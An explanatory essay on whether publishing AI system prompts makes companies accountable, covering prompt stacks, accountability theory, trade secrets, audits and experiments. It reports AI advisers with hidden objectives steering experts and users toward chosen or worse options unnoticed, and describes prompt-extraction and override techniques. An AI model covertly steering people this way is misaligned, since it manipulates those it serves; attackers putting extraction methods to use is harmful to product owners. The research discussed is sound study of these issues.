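# Whether publishing system prompts makes AI companies accountable for how their models behave

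## What a system prompt is and what accountability requires

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot. It usually gives the chatbot a name and a role, lists what it should do and avoid, and supplies facts that the model would otherwise lack. Users normally don't see it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok, publish some of their system prompts, and governments have begun to ask for system prompts. Whether publication makes a company accountable for its chatbot's behaviour depends on how much of that behaviour comes from the prompt and on what anybody can do after reading it.

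Suppose an online kitchenware shop pays an AI company for access to a model and uses it to run a shopping assistant. The shop's system prompt is about a page long and includes the line "When a customer asks about kettles, recommend Alder first." (Alder is an invented brand.) A customer asks which kettle copes best with hard water, and the assistant recommends the Alder.

### How a chatbot makes a reply

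Before the model computes anything, ordinary software assembles its input. The *Model Spec* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how the company's models should behave and defines this input as a list of messages, each labeled by source. "System" marks text from OpenAI, "developer" marks text from the business that built the application, "user" marks the customer's words, "assistant" marks the model's earlier replies, and "tool" marks the output of other programs. OpenAI wants system messages to override developer messages and developer messages to override user messages, while tool output has no authority of its own. Under this scheme the kettle line is part of a developer message, though researchers often call both system and developer messages system prompts.

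If the assistant can search the shop's stock, the input must also include a description of what the search does, when to use it and how to phrase a request. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a page of instructions for programmers, shows how this works on the company's API, the channel through which other businesses' software sends requests to Claude. When a request includes tools, the API builds a new, longer system prompt. It opens with a sentence about the available tools, followed by formatting rules, the tool definitions, the business's own system prompt and the tool configuration. The shop's text therefore ends up in the middle of a text that the shop did not write. Anthropic advises programmers to explain in each description when the model should and shouldn't use the tool, so tool descriptions also contain instructions about behaviour. The shop could delete its kettle line and write into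 the description of its stock search that Alder products suit most customers, and the effect might be much the same.

The software may also add memory, which consists of notes kept from the customer's earlier conversations. It may also use retrieval, which fetches documents, product pages or search results and inserts them into the input. Retrieval often happens partway through producing a reply. The model produces a request to the stock search, a separate program runs it, the software appends the results as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer input. This loop can repeat several times before the reply is finished. In very long conversations, ChatGPT drops part of the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

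*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls the layers of instructions from different parties a "prompt stack". The term is most useful if it also covers tool descriptions and memory. The parties mostly can't see each other's layers. OpenAI may insert system messages that the shop never learns of, and the customer sees neither those messages nor the shop's page. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) observes that in some supply chains no single party is well placed to know all the instructions behind a reply.

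The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Software splits the whole stack into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. It picks one, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The kettle line affects the reply only through this process, as a few tokens among what may be thousands, and the weights determine how much difference it makes.

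Customers may not see what the model produces, because a filter, which is a separate program, can block or replace a reply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of a product that matter besides the model. Anthropic explains in its published prompt for Claude Fable 5 that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities (skills that can serve harmful as well as legitimate ends), and approved organisations get Mythos 5 without them. Somebody who knew everything about the shared model would still not know which requests each product turns away.

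A published prompt shows only part of all this. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page that introduces the company's published texts, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats run on unpublished versions. Updates to the prompt don't apply to the API, so the published text doesn't show what a shop building on Claude has put in front of its customers. Tool descriptions have also been missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of that nonprofit's review of AI companies, noted their absence, citing a report by the software developer Simon Willison. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) had to rely on a leak to read them. Some of the rest, such as the memory kept for each customer, could not sensibly be published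 because it is private and differs from one customer to the next.

### What training fixes and what a prompt can change

A company first trains a model on a huge body of text, after which the model can continue almost any passage. In post-training, the company fine-tunes the model on example conversations and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards better replies, to teach it manners, values and what to refuse. To change any of that in the weights, the company has to train the model again. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, stress that a company can instead change a system prompt instantly by editing text, as xAI did several times within a week in July 2025.

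Anthropic has used that speed both to add a rule of conduct to finished models and to give a model news. Willison (2025) highlighted a passage in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 under which Claude need not apologise to people who insult it and can insist on dignity. On November 19, 2025, Anthropic added the same passage to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it had already released. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about how Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. Those events came after the end of the model's training data, and according to the prompt, Claude knows of them "only from this notice".

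So a line in a system prompt often addresses behavior that training alone did not make what the company wanted. Willison similarly suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before the company told it to stop. A missing line is ambiguous, because the company may not care about the matter or training may already have taken care of it.

The boundary also moves from one generation of models to the next. The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported that Anthropic cut 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the new Fable 5 models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. OpenAI's written guidance once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but the company now finds that they learn to do so through reinforcement learning. If a rule in one published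 prompt is missing from the next, a reader can't tell from the texts alone whether the company has dropped the policy or no longer needs to write it down. In the shop's case, a model that had learned to favor Alder from thousands of old sales chats would do so without the line about kettles, and the published prompt would look neutral.

### System prompts and model specifications

A model specification is easy to confuse with a system prompt. It states how a company intends its models to behave, and the company uses it to guide training and testing. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the current edition on October 29, 2026. That edition arranges its guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. It also has a new subsection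 on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A system prompt is part of the input a product gives the model in a conversation, and any effect it has is on that conversation. A specification mostly affects the model earlier, through training, and some of the behavior it describes is not yet in place. OpenAI usually aims its Model Spec up to three months ahead of its present models and gives several reasons why the models fall short of it. Training may lag behind an update to the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI adds that the Spec describes only the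 model, while the product also includes memory, custom instructions and enforcement.

The two documents are more useful together. OpenAI promises in the Spec that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. An outsider needs to see the system messages to check that promise. Someone who has only the messages can't compare them with the company's own stated standards. The shop in the example has published no specification, so a customer who finds the kettle line can't say that the shop broke its word.

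### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" to mean almost any good quality in an organisation, such as openness, fairness or efficiency. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given body is accountable. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written with the institutions of the European Union in mind, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it has done, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

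Scholars have disputed the last element. Some would count it as accountability if the actor only reports, justifies itself and debates. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The sanctions don't have to be imposed. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. When an ombudsman exposes mismanagement, for example, parliament can put pressure on the minister.

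This definition requires more than transparency. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability because it may give forums the information they need, but openness doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. He also excludes accounts that the actor is free to give in whatever form it likes. But he allows that the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, so a company that publishes its prompts by choice could still qualify. Still, a prompt rarely includes the reasons for its instructions, and posting it on a web page doesn't in itself give people a way to question the company.

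Bovens wrote about public bodies. Companies answer to different forums, including regulators, courts, customers and the press, but the parts of the accountability relation apply to them well enough. For a published prompt, the parts become four questions: whether the text affects the model's behaviour, whether it is the text in use, whether anyone competent reads it, and whether a reader can bring about a consequence.

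The kettle line accounts for the assistant's conduct only if it affects what the assistant recommends. The shop could test this by asking about kettles a few hundred times with the line in place and a few hundred times without it, changing nothing else. If the Alder is the top recommendation equally often in both cases, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the weights or in the order in which the stock search returns its results. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, separates the assumption that a prompt reveals what the company intends from the assumption that writing a constraint into a prompt makes the system obey it. Policymakers tend to treat the two as one. The kettle line is good evidence of the shop's intentions even if the assistant ignores it, but what affects the customer is the assistant's recommendation.

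Even if the shop acts in good faith, the page it publishes may be missing a line that matters. The shop might have posted the text in March and added the line in May, or its phone app might use a different version of the prompt. A customer can't settle this by asking the assistant to recite its instructions. Some companies instruct their models to keep prompts secret, and *Position is Power*, by Neumann and colleagues, considers what models tell users about their prompts to be unreliable.

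Then somebody has to read the page and understand it. A shopper in a hurry won't, but a consumer-protection official might. The official would want to know whether Alder pays for its place, which the line doesn't reveal. The official would have to question the shop, compare the model's answers with and without the line, and work out who is responsible, since the shop, a software contractor and the model's maker may each have added instructions. Bovens calls this last difficulty the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what to an organisation's conduct.

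Finally, the reader needs some way to put pressure on the shop. Customers can leave if they hear about the line and have another shop to go to. A journalist can embarrass the owner, and an official can act if a rule forbids undisclosed favouritism. If none of this is likely, the shop can publish the line and go on recommending the Alder. But a forum can also change behaviour before anyone complains, because actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust. A shop manager who knows that an official might read the prompt may never write the kettle line. Bovens describes a similar effect when school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

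## The arguments for and against publishing

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who worry about far more powerful AI, argued that month in *Make The Prompt Public* that other companies should publish theirs too.

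### The case for publishing

Someone inside an AI company who wants its chatbot to take a side in a controversy can retrain the model, but that often takes weeks or months. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt is much quicker, and nobody outside the company sees the change. If the company publishes the prompt, outsiders can read the new sentences and judge the company for them. AI Futures was concerned about advertising as well as political bias. It imagined a user who tells ChatGPT that they feel sad and gets a recommendation for a particular brand of antidepressant.

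This argument requires only that the prompt be the easiest place to interfere with a chatbot, not that it control everything the chatbot does. Publishing the prompt then leaves anyone who wants to manipulate the chatbot with slower methods that involve more people. AI Futures accepts that a company with a long-term plan could still use those methods. Such a company could fine-tune the model to steer opinion more subtly than Grok did, and then publish a prompt with nothing suspicious in it.

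AI Futures also asks companies to publish their model specifications. In its account of training, a company writes down the values it wants, people and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, and the company trains the model on them. Releasing all of this material would be impractical, and few outsiders could sort through it, but releasing the original document is easy. OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less done so already. AI Futures found their specifications boring and considered that a good thing. In the long term, it worries that a specification might require a very powerful AI to obey the chief executive even against its usual ethics. Outsiders would want to object to that clause before anyone used the system.

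A specification is weaker evidence than a genuine published prompt, because the model receives the text of the prompt, whereas thousands of training examples come between a specification and the finished model. A company could publish a neutral specification and write slanted examples, and the result would be hard to tell from the training failures that OpenAI openly expects. A company can also change a model's behavior by rewriting a tool description or altering what a search returns, about as quickly as it can edit a prompt. AI Futures concedes in a footnote that some people suspected the Grok instruction came in through a peripheral tool, in which case prompt transparency would have been "a red herring".

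A dishonest company could also publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures thinks ordinary corporate law covers this, as it covers carmakers that might lie about emissions. Regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and most companies are honest about most things. AI Futures would add legal protection for whistleblowers, like that in a bill US senator Chuck Grassley had recently proposed. An employee could then collect a reward for reporting that their company had trained its model on a secret specification.

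This answer works better for training than for prompts. Training takes a team, any member of which might talk, while one person can edit a prompt in minutes and may be the only one who knows. Outsiders also can't check the text on a company's server the way an outside laboratory can test a car's exhaust. And a company can withhold an objectionable prompt without lying. Anthropic openly leaves some prompt versions unpublished, so if one of them contained something objectionable, Anthropic would have told no lie about it that a court could punish.

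Some text is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI's specification explains which bomb-related topics its models may discuss, and AI Futures imagines a later version that lists the most dangerous techniques so that the model can avoid them. AI Futures would let the company black out the list if the company explains why and outside experts confirm that the hidden passage contains nothing else. Readers would at least know that something was missing and who had read it. This suits a list of weapons techniques, which changes slowly and which recognised experts can assess. It would be harder to apply to a prompt that the company edits every few days, because experts would have to approve each change to a hidden passage. It's also unclear who would be qualified to review a hidden passage about elections or the company's owner.

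AI Futures recommends that governments consider requiring publication, and suggests that a rule in any large market would force companies to be transparent worldwide. That seems optimistic, because a company can vary its prompt between countries far more easily than its model, so it might publish only the version that the rule covers.

### What attackers and customers could do with a prompt

Companies that keep their prompts secret often cite security. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit in its guidance *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. Somebody who learns the limit might look for a way around it. A prompt can also reveal which users are allowed to change records, or what the model has been told to refuse.

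OWASP nevertheless advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. If a customer can exceed the transaction limit by talking to the chatbot, the bank's mistake was to let a language model enforce the limit when ordinary software could have done it. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules anyway by sending requests and watching the replies. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* describes a systematic way to do this, using a model trained to guess hidden prompts from a product's normal answers. Willison considers prompts not worth protecting and compares them to the code of a web page, which people can view if they try hard enough.

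*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) gives both sides some support. Over 80 percent of the applications it tested leaked prompt content, but only 0.8 percent of cases exposed internal defence rules that would help an attacker. Secrecy therefore does little to protect most products, and companies have reason to redact the rare sensitive passage or move it into other software. Secrecy also hinders honest readers more than attackers, because an attacker can try out an extracted prompt and tolerate a few wrong lines, while a journalist who wants to accuse a company of bias needs to know that the incriminating line is real.

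Ordinary customers could exploit a published prompt too. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine this worry for automated decisions about people, such as loans and job applications, and include decisions made with language models. They conclude that disclosure seriously raises the risk of gaming only under four conditions:

- The system relies on an imperfect sign of what it is meant to measure.
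- People can change that sign.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- Changing it doesn't make them any more deserving of the result.

The kitchenware shop would meet all four if its prompt included an instruction to give a discount to anyone who mentions a lower price elsewhere. Customers would soon learn to mention one. The line about Alder kettles gives customers nothing to exploit, so if the shop cited gaming as a reason to hide that line, it would be protecting itself. Cofone and Strandburg expect such cases, and they don't think companies should decide for themselves when secrecy is necessary.

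### Trade secrets

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for medical professionals, sued its rival Pathway Medical in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into the tool and then repeatedly asking the tool for its system prompts. OpenEvidence called the prompts the "most critical information" behind the platform's value.

Several of the legal experts interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) were sceptical. US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, and James Grimmelmann of Cornell University described prompt extraction as a common form of it. He thought OpenEvidence had exaggerated the damage, since a system prompt is "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) are more sympathetic to the claim. They compare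 system prompts to source code, which also determines how a product behaves and which companies can keep secret after the product is sold. They think a court might treat extraction as improper, especially if it breaks the product's terms of use.

The suit against Pathway didn't settle the matter, because OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025 after Doximity, another rival it was suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity settled their own dispute in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

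Even if OpenEvidence had won, the ruling would have done little to settle whether governments may require publication. One purpose of trade-secret law is to stop rivals from stealing, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that this purpose is irrelevant when the law orders disclosure. The other concern is that companies will invest less if competitors can copy the results. They reply that companies can often recover their investment without secrecy, for instance by being first to market or by using copyright and patents.

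How well that reply works depends on the company. Anthropic and xAI have spent most of their money on models, and publishing a prompt doesn't give away the weights. The objection is strongest for small businesses that build on somebody else's model, which are also the ones that publish least. They may own little besides their prompts and data, so Grimmelmann's thin layer could be most of what sets them apart from competitors.

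Keeping prompts secret also makes it legally riskier for outsiders to check them. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, expects AI companies to combine trade-secret law with terms of use that restrict reverse engineering, and Rutgers Law says this will affect both private parties and governments seeking transparency. Gershenson and Pope warn that people who extract prompts in breach of these terms may be liable. A researcher who extracts a prompt to look for bias could breach the same terms as a competitor, but anyone can study a published prompt without extracting it.

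### Bias that moves and text written for show

If companies expect people to read their prompts, they may put embarrassing instructions somewhere else. AI Futures answers this with the public specification, which covers training but leaves out tool descriptions, retrieved documents and filters. A rule could require companies to publish tool descriptions as well, but a company could still influence what its search returns. Hiding instructions carries some risk for the company, however, because an employee who moves a line out of the published prompt leaves a trace. If someone discovers the line, the company will struggle to call the move an accident.

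Publication may also change what companies write in their prompts. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, reviews 287 papers and finds contradictory claims about what prompts can achieve. It warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt may appear to satisfy a principle such as neutrality while the model behaves differently in long conversations or unfamiliar situations. A company could then meet a disclosure rule with a prompt drafted to signal the right values. Officials are likely to read "must" in a prompt as they would in a contract, but its effect on a model depends on the model's training, the surrounding wording and the rest of the prompt stack.

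Neumann and colleagues also expect officials to be tempted to use prompts for more and more purposes, including some for which they don't work, because prompts are easy to write. The officials would have a "false sense of control" and might neglect better remedies. Neumann and colleagues don't conclude that governments should ignore prompts, but they want companies to back up the text with tests of behaviour, record each version and the reasons for changing it, and account for how instructions from different parties interact.

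Companies have more reason to keep empty promises out of a system prompt than out of a corporate values statement, because every added line makes the model's input longer and may change its replies in ways the company doesn't want. But this is a weak safeguard if such promises usually have little effect on the replies.

The compliance illusion and AI Futures' hopes for deterrence are both based on the idea that companies write differently when they expect readers. Suppose the kitchenware shop deletes its line about kettles before publishing. If the assistant then recommends whichever kettle works best with hard water, publication has helped the customer. But if the shop has only moved the line into a tool description, the published prompt is misleading. An outsider would have to check the assistant's recommendations to find out which had happened.

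*Seeing without knowing*, which Ananny and Crawford wrote before companies began publishing system prompts, is about algorithms in general. They argue that seeing a system may not lead to understanding it, and that understanding it may not lead to control, although people who call for transparency often assume both. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had full access to the system and still couldn't say precisely where the problem lay. People who do understand what is wrong may have no power to change it, and exposing the problem can then make them more cynical. Ananny and Crawford add that a disclosure may be so large that it hides what matters, and that it describes a system only at one moment.

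Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at how its software, people and institutions work together, instead of trying to see inside it. This suits chatbots, whose replies depend on weights, tools and several parties' instructions. Prompts are written in ordinary language, so a reader can spot an order to favour Alder without technical training. But someone who has read the order may easily think they understand the whole assistant. Ananny and Crawford acknowledge that looking inside a system can give insight and lead to further investigation. Their argument is a good reason to examine more than the prompt, but it gives companies little reason to withhold it.

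### Confidential review by auditors

A company could instead show its prompts to independent auditors. Lin, Zhu and colleagues propose this in *AISPA* (2026), after auditing prompts from 88 commercial products. They regard secrecy as "partly legitimate" because it protects proprietary design and protects products against attack. Developers would submit prompts before launch, and auditors would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. Prompts that pass could receive a certificate that the public can look up. If a prompt fails, its developer would receive a detailed report and advice on how to fix it.

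An auditor could see things that no company would publish, such as defence rules, and could ask for the tool descriptions and every version in use. An auditor can also question the company, which Bovens says a forum must be able to do and which the reader of a web page usually can't. Publishing a prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and auditors would at least provide one. According to Neumann and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for evaluators to receive the system prompt.

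A review before launch can't cover later changes to the prompt. Grok was already in use when it began talking about South Africa, and nobody would have learned of a later edit from a certificate issued at launch. Publishing the prompt with a dated history of changes would deal with this better, provided the published text is the one in use. Confidential review also requires the public to trust the auditors, whose independence depends partly on who chooses and pays them. Auditors also mostly check for what their standards cover, while a member of the public might spot a problem outside those standards because they happen to know that the shop's owner is married to the founder of Alder.

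Cofone and Strandburg argue that a government can require different disclosures to competitors, customers and the general public, because each uses information differently, and can have the sensitive parts sent to an auditor. They would start with error rates and differences in results between groups, which companies can disclose without helping people game the system or giving away secrets. If a worrying pattern appeared, the company would have to explain it and could be ordered to disclose more. The shop might begin by reporting how often its assistant recommends each brand. If Alder came first far more often than its quality or price could explain, an official would have good reason to demand the prompt, the tool descriptions and any contract with Alder.

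### Which disputes evidence can settle

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers can test whether a line matters, as the shop could with its kettle line, and can test the security objection by giving attackers the prompt in only some trials. Investigations of past failures can show whether the cause was usually in the prompt, which bears on both AI Futures' claim about the easiest place to interfere and the worry about displacement. Comparing published prompts with extracted ones can reveal discrepancies, though extracted prompts may contain errors. To find out whether publication deters bad instructions or only hides them, researchers would need to track both the prompt and the chatbot's behaviour before and after a company starts publishing.

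People can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much commercial harm is acceptable for the sake of openness, or about to whom a company owes an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, to varying degrees. Someone who thinks a company answers only to its owners and customers could accept every finding in favour of publication but oppose making it compulsory.

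## Experiments on how far prompts determine behaviour

In some experiments, a sentence or two in the system prompt made a large difference to how a model behaved, and even to the decisions of people who never saw the prompt. In others, models did not follow their prompts, or acted towards goals that were not in any prompt.

### Telling a chatbot who it is talking to

A company might add a line such as "You are talking to a socialist" to make a chatbot's answers more relevant. *Position is Power*, by Neumann and colleagues, measured the effects of such lines. The study used six commercial models, a large and a small one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 50 descriptions of people, such as atheist, nationalist and union leader. Most of the descriptions came from categories that European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive.

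In one condition, the system prompt named the user's group and told the model to answer in keeping with that identity. In another, the system prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant", and the user's own message named the group ("I am a socialist"). The model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored each description for negative sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the score of the least negative description from that of the most negative one. The average of these 50 gaps measures how much the model's descriptions depend on the user's stated group.

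The average gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.335 larger when the system prompt named the user's group than when the user named it. The difference was 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. When the system prompt said the user was a socialist, Sonnet accused centrists of protecting economic inequality. When it said the user was a nationalist, Sonnet wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. Users who introduced themselves as socialists or nationalists got almost the same neutral description of centrists.

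The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should get an organ transplant first. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which, without ties, is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D. When the user's message gave the same information, it ranked them A, B, C, D. Only B and C switched order, so five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Gemini also wrote its answer to the system prompt version in a crude imitation of Black American slang.

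In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the model's usual ones than naming it in the user's message did. But in the larger models, only hinting at the group through tastes and habits had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt.

The experiment is better evidence that system prompts affect behaviour than that the position of the text does. Only the system-prompt version told the model to stay true to the user's identity, so some of the difference may come from that extra instruction. The models also date from 2024. But the extra instruction makes little difference to what the experiment shows about reading published prompts. Two plausible sentences about the user led Claude to insult centrists. Neither sentence mentioned centrists, so a reader could easily have approved both.

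### Analysts working with a biased agent

A slanted description does limited harm if people recognise the slant. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether experts do. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. They spent about an hour with Claude Code assessing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

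*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices of method, each with two defensible options, that participants had to make before their final recommendation. For instance, they could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The researchers put the result in a system prompt that the participants couldn't see. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent also had instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other side.

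Participants chose the method the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86 versus 14 percent). Among participants who had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed the rate of switching by 53 percentage points.

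The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the recommendation depended on the method. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four choices of method alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. So a prompt that never mentioned the programme's future might still have helped to decide it.

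When the participants explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Every option was also reasonable, so going along with the agent wasn't a mistake. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) describes the task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about.

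But people also follow bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four ways to handle a situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was better than the rest, but some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse one. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 79 to 87 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful.

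These two experiments make a strong case for publishing prompts. The analysts didn't recognise the agent's lean after working with it for an hour, but anyone who read the system prompt would have seen it immediately. The shop's customers are in much the same position but have less expertise. Lasser expects that reading a company's system prompt may become the most useful thing its compliance staff can do.

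Lasser also points out that a company can train the same leaning into a model, where it is much harder to see. Herdagdelen and colleagues also worried about models' own preferences. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), which summarises the trial, questions the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

### Contradictory findings in 287 papers

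The review *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, looked at what researchers in general believe system prompts can do. A search of the academic database Scopus for 2022 to 2025 produced 923 records. The reviewers read 373 papers in full and kept 287. They extracted each paper's claims about what system-level instructions are for or what they achieve, sorted the claims by goal, and noted whether each claim was favourable or critical. They found both kinds for all eight goals:

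| Goal | Favourable claims | Critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values explicitly can make unsafe replies less frequent | Models follow familiar values such as helpfulness more reliably than values that users define |
| Accessibility | People can change a model's behaviour quickly by editing text | People can read the text and still be unable to predict its effect |
| Adaptability | Prompts can fit a model to a specialised field or role | Models forget rules in long prompts, and some roles have almost random effects |
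| Performance | Good prompts can improve accuracy | Some studies find no effect, and fine-tuning can work better |
| Stability | Ranking instructions by priority helps to keep behaviour consistent | Putting the same instructions in a different order can change the replies |
| Security | Defensive prompts can block many attacks | Attackers can use a system prompt to get around a model's safeguards |
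| Implementation | Software can write effective prompts automatically | Automatically written prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
| Auditability | Standard tests and good records make prompts easier to check | Results for one model often don't hold for another |

The review collected claims, including claims about what prompts are meant to do, and didn't combine the sizes of the effects, so it doesn't show that prompts usually fail. Two papers that seem to disagree may both be right about the models they tested. But if results depend this much on the model and the task, nobody can use a general rule to work out a chatbot's behaviour from its prompt, and a reader needs evidence about the particular model. This is why Neumann and colleagues warn of a compliance illusion.

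### When system and user instructions conflict

Many lines in a system prompt have no visible effect until a user asks for something they forbid. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested such conflicts in eight models with public weights. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in plain prose" and "answer in JSON" (a data format for software), so that a program could check which instruction a reply had obeyed. Combining these pairs with 50 tasks and many phrasings produced 114,800 prompts for each model.

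All eight models followed an instruction more than 94 percent of the time when it was the only one present. When the user gave an instruction opposite to the one in the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt between 10 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96 percent of the time.

The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message to test whether the models treated the system prompt as an authority. They compared how often a model followed the first instruction there with how often it followed the same instruction in the system prompt. Moving the instruction to the system prompt raised obedience by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. It made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B, whose input software has no separate place for a system prompt and adds the text to the user's message.

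The researchers could also change which instruction Llama-3.1-8B followed without changing the prompt. A simple classifier could predict with 97 percent accuracy which instruction the model would follow, using the numbers inside the model just before it began its reply. The researchers then added a fixed pattern of numbers to one of the model's internal layers as it wrote. On four of the conflicts, the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system prompt rose from 13 to 53 percent. Someone with full control of a model can therefore change how often it obeys a system prompt, and a reader comparing the prompts would see no difference.

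The models in these experiments were mostly small, and the instructions concerned format and style. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including large commercial models, on a wider range of rules. In one test, the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". In others, the system prompt forbids the model to name competitors or use a certain tool. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of conflicts. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1 percent and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B in 60.4 percent. None of these three is its company's newest model.

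The type of rule also mattered. Models kept to limits on topics and opinions 93.8 percent of the time, but to a ban on using any tools only 53.2 percent of the time. The wording of the rule made a difference too. When the user directly asked for a violation, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3 percent of the time, and 93.2 percent of the time when added clauses told them to ignore attempts to override it. For Qwen, the figure rose from 33.1 to 70.6 percent. If only one of two companies' prompts included such clauses, an official comparing them might dismiss the clauses as padding and judge the policies identical.

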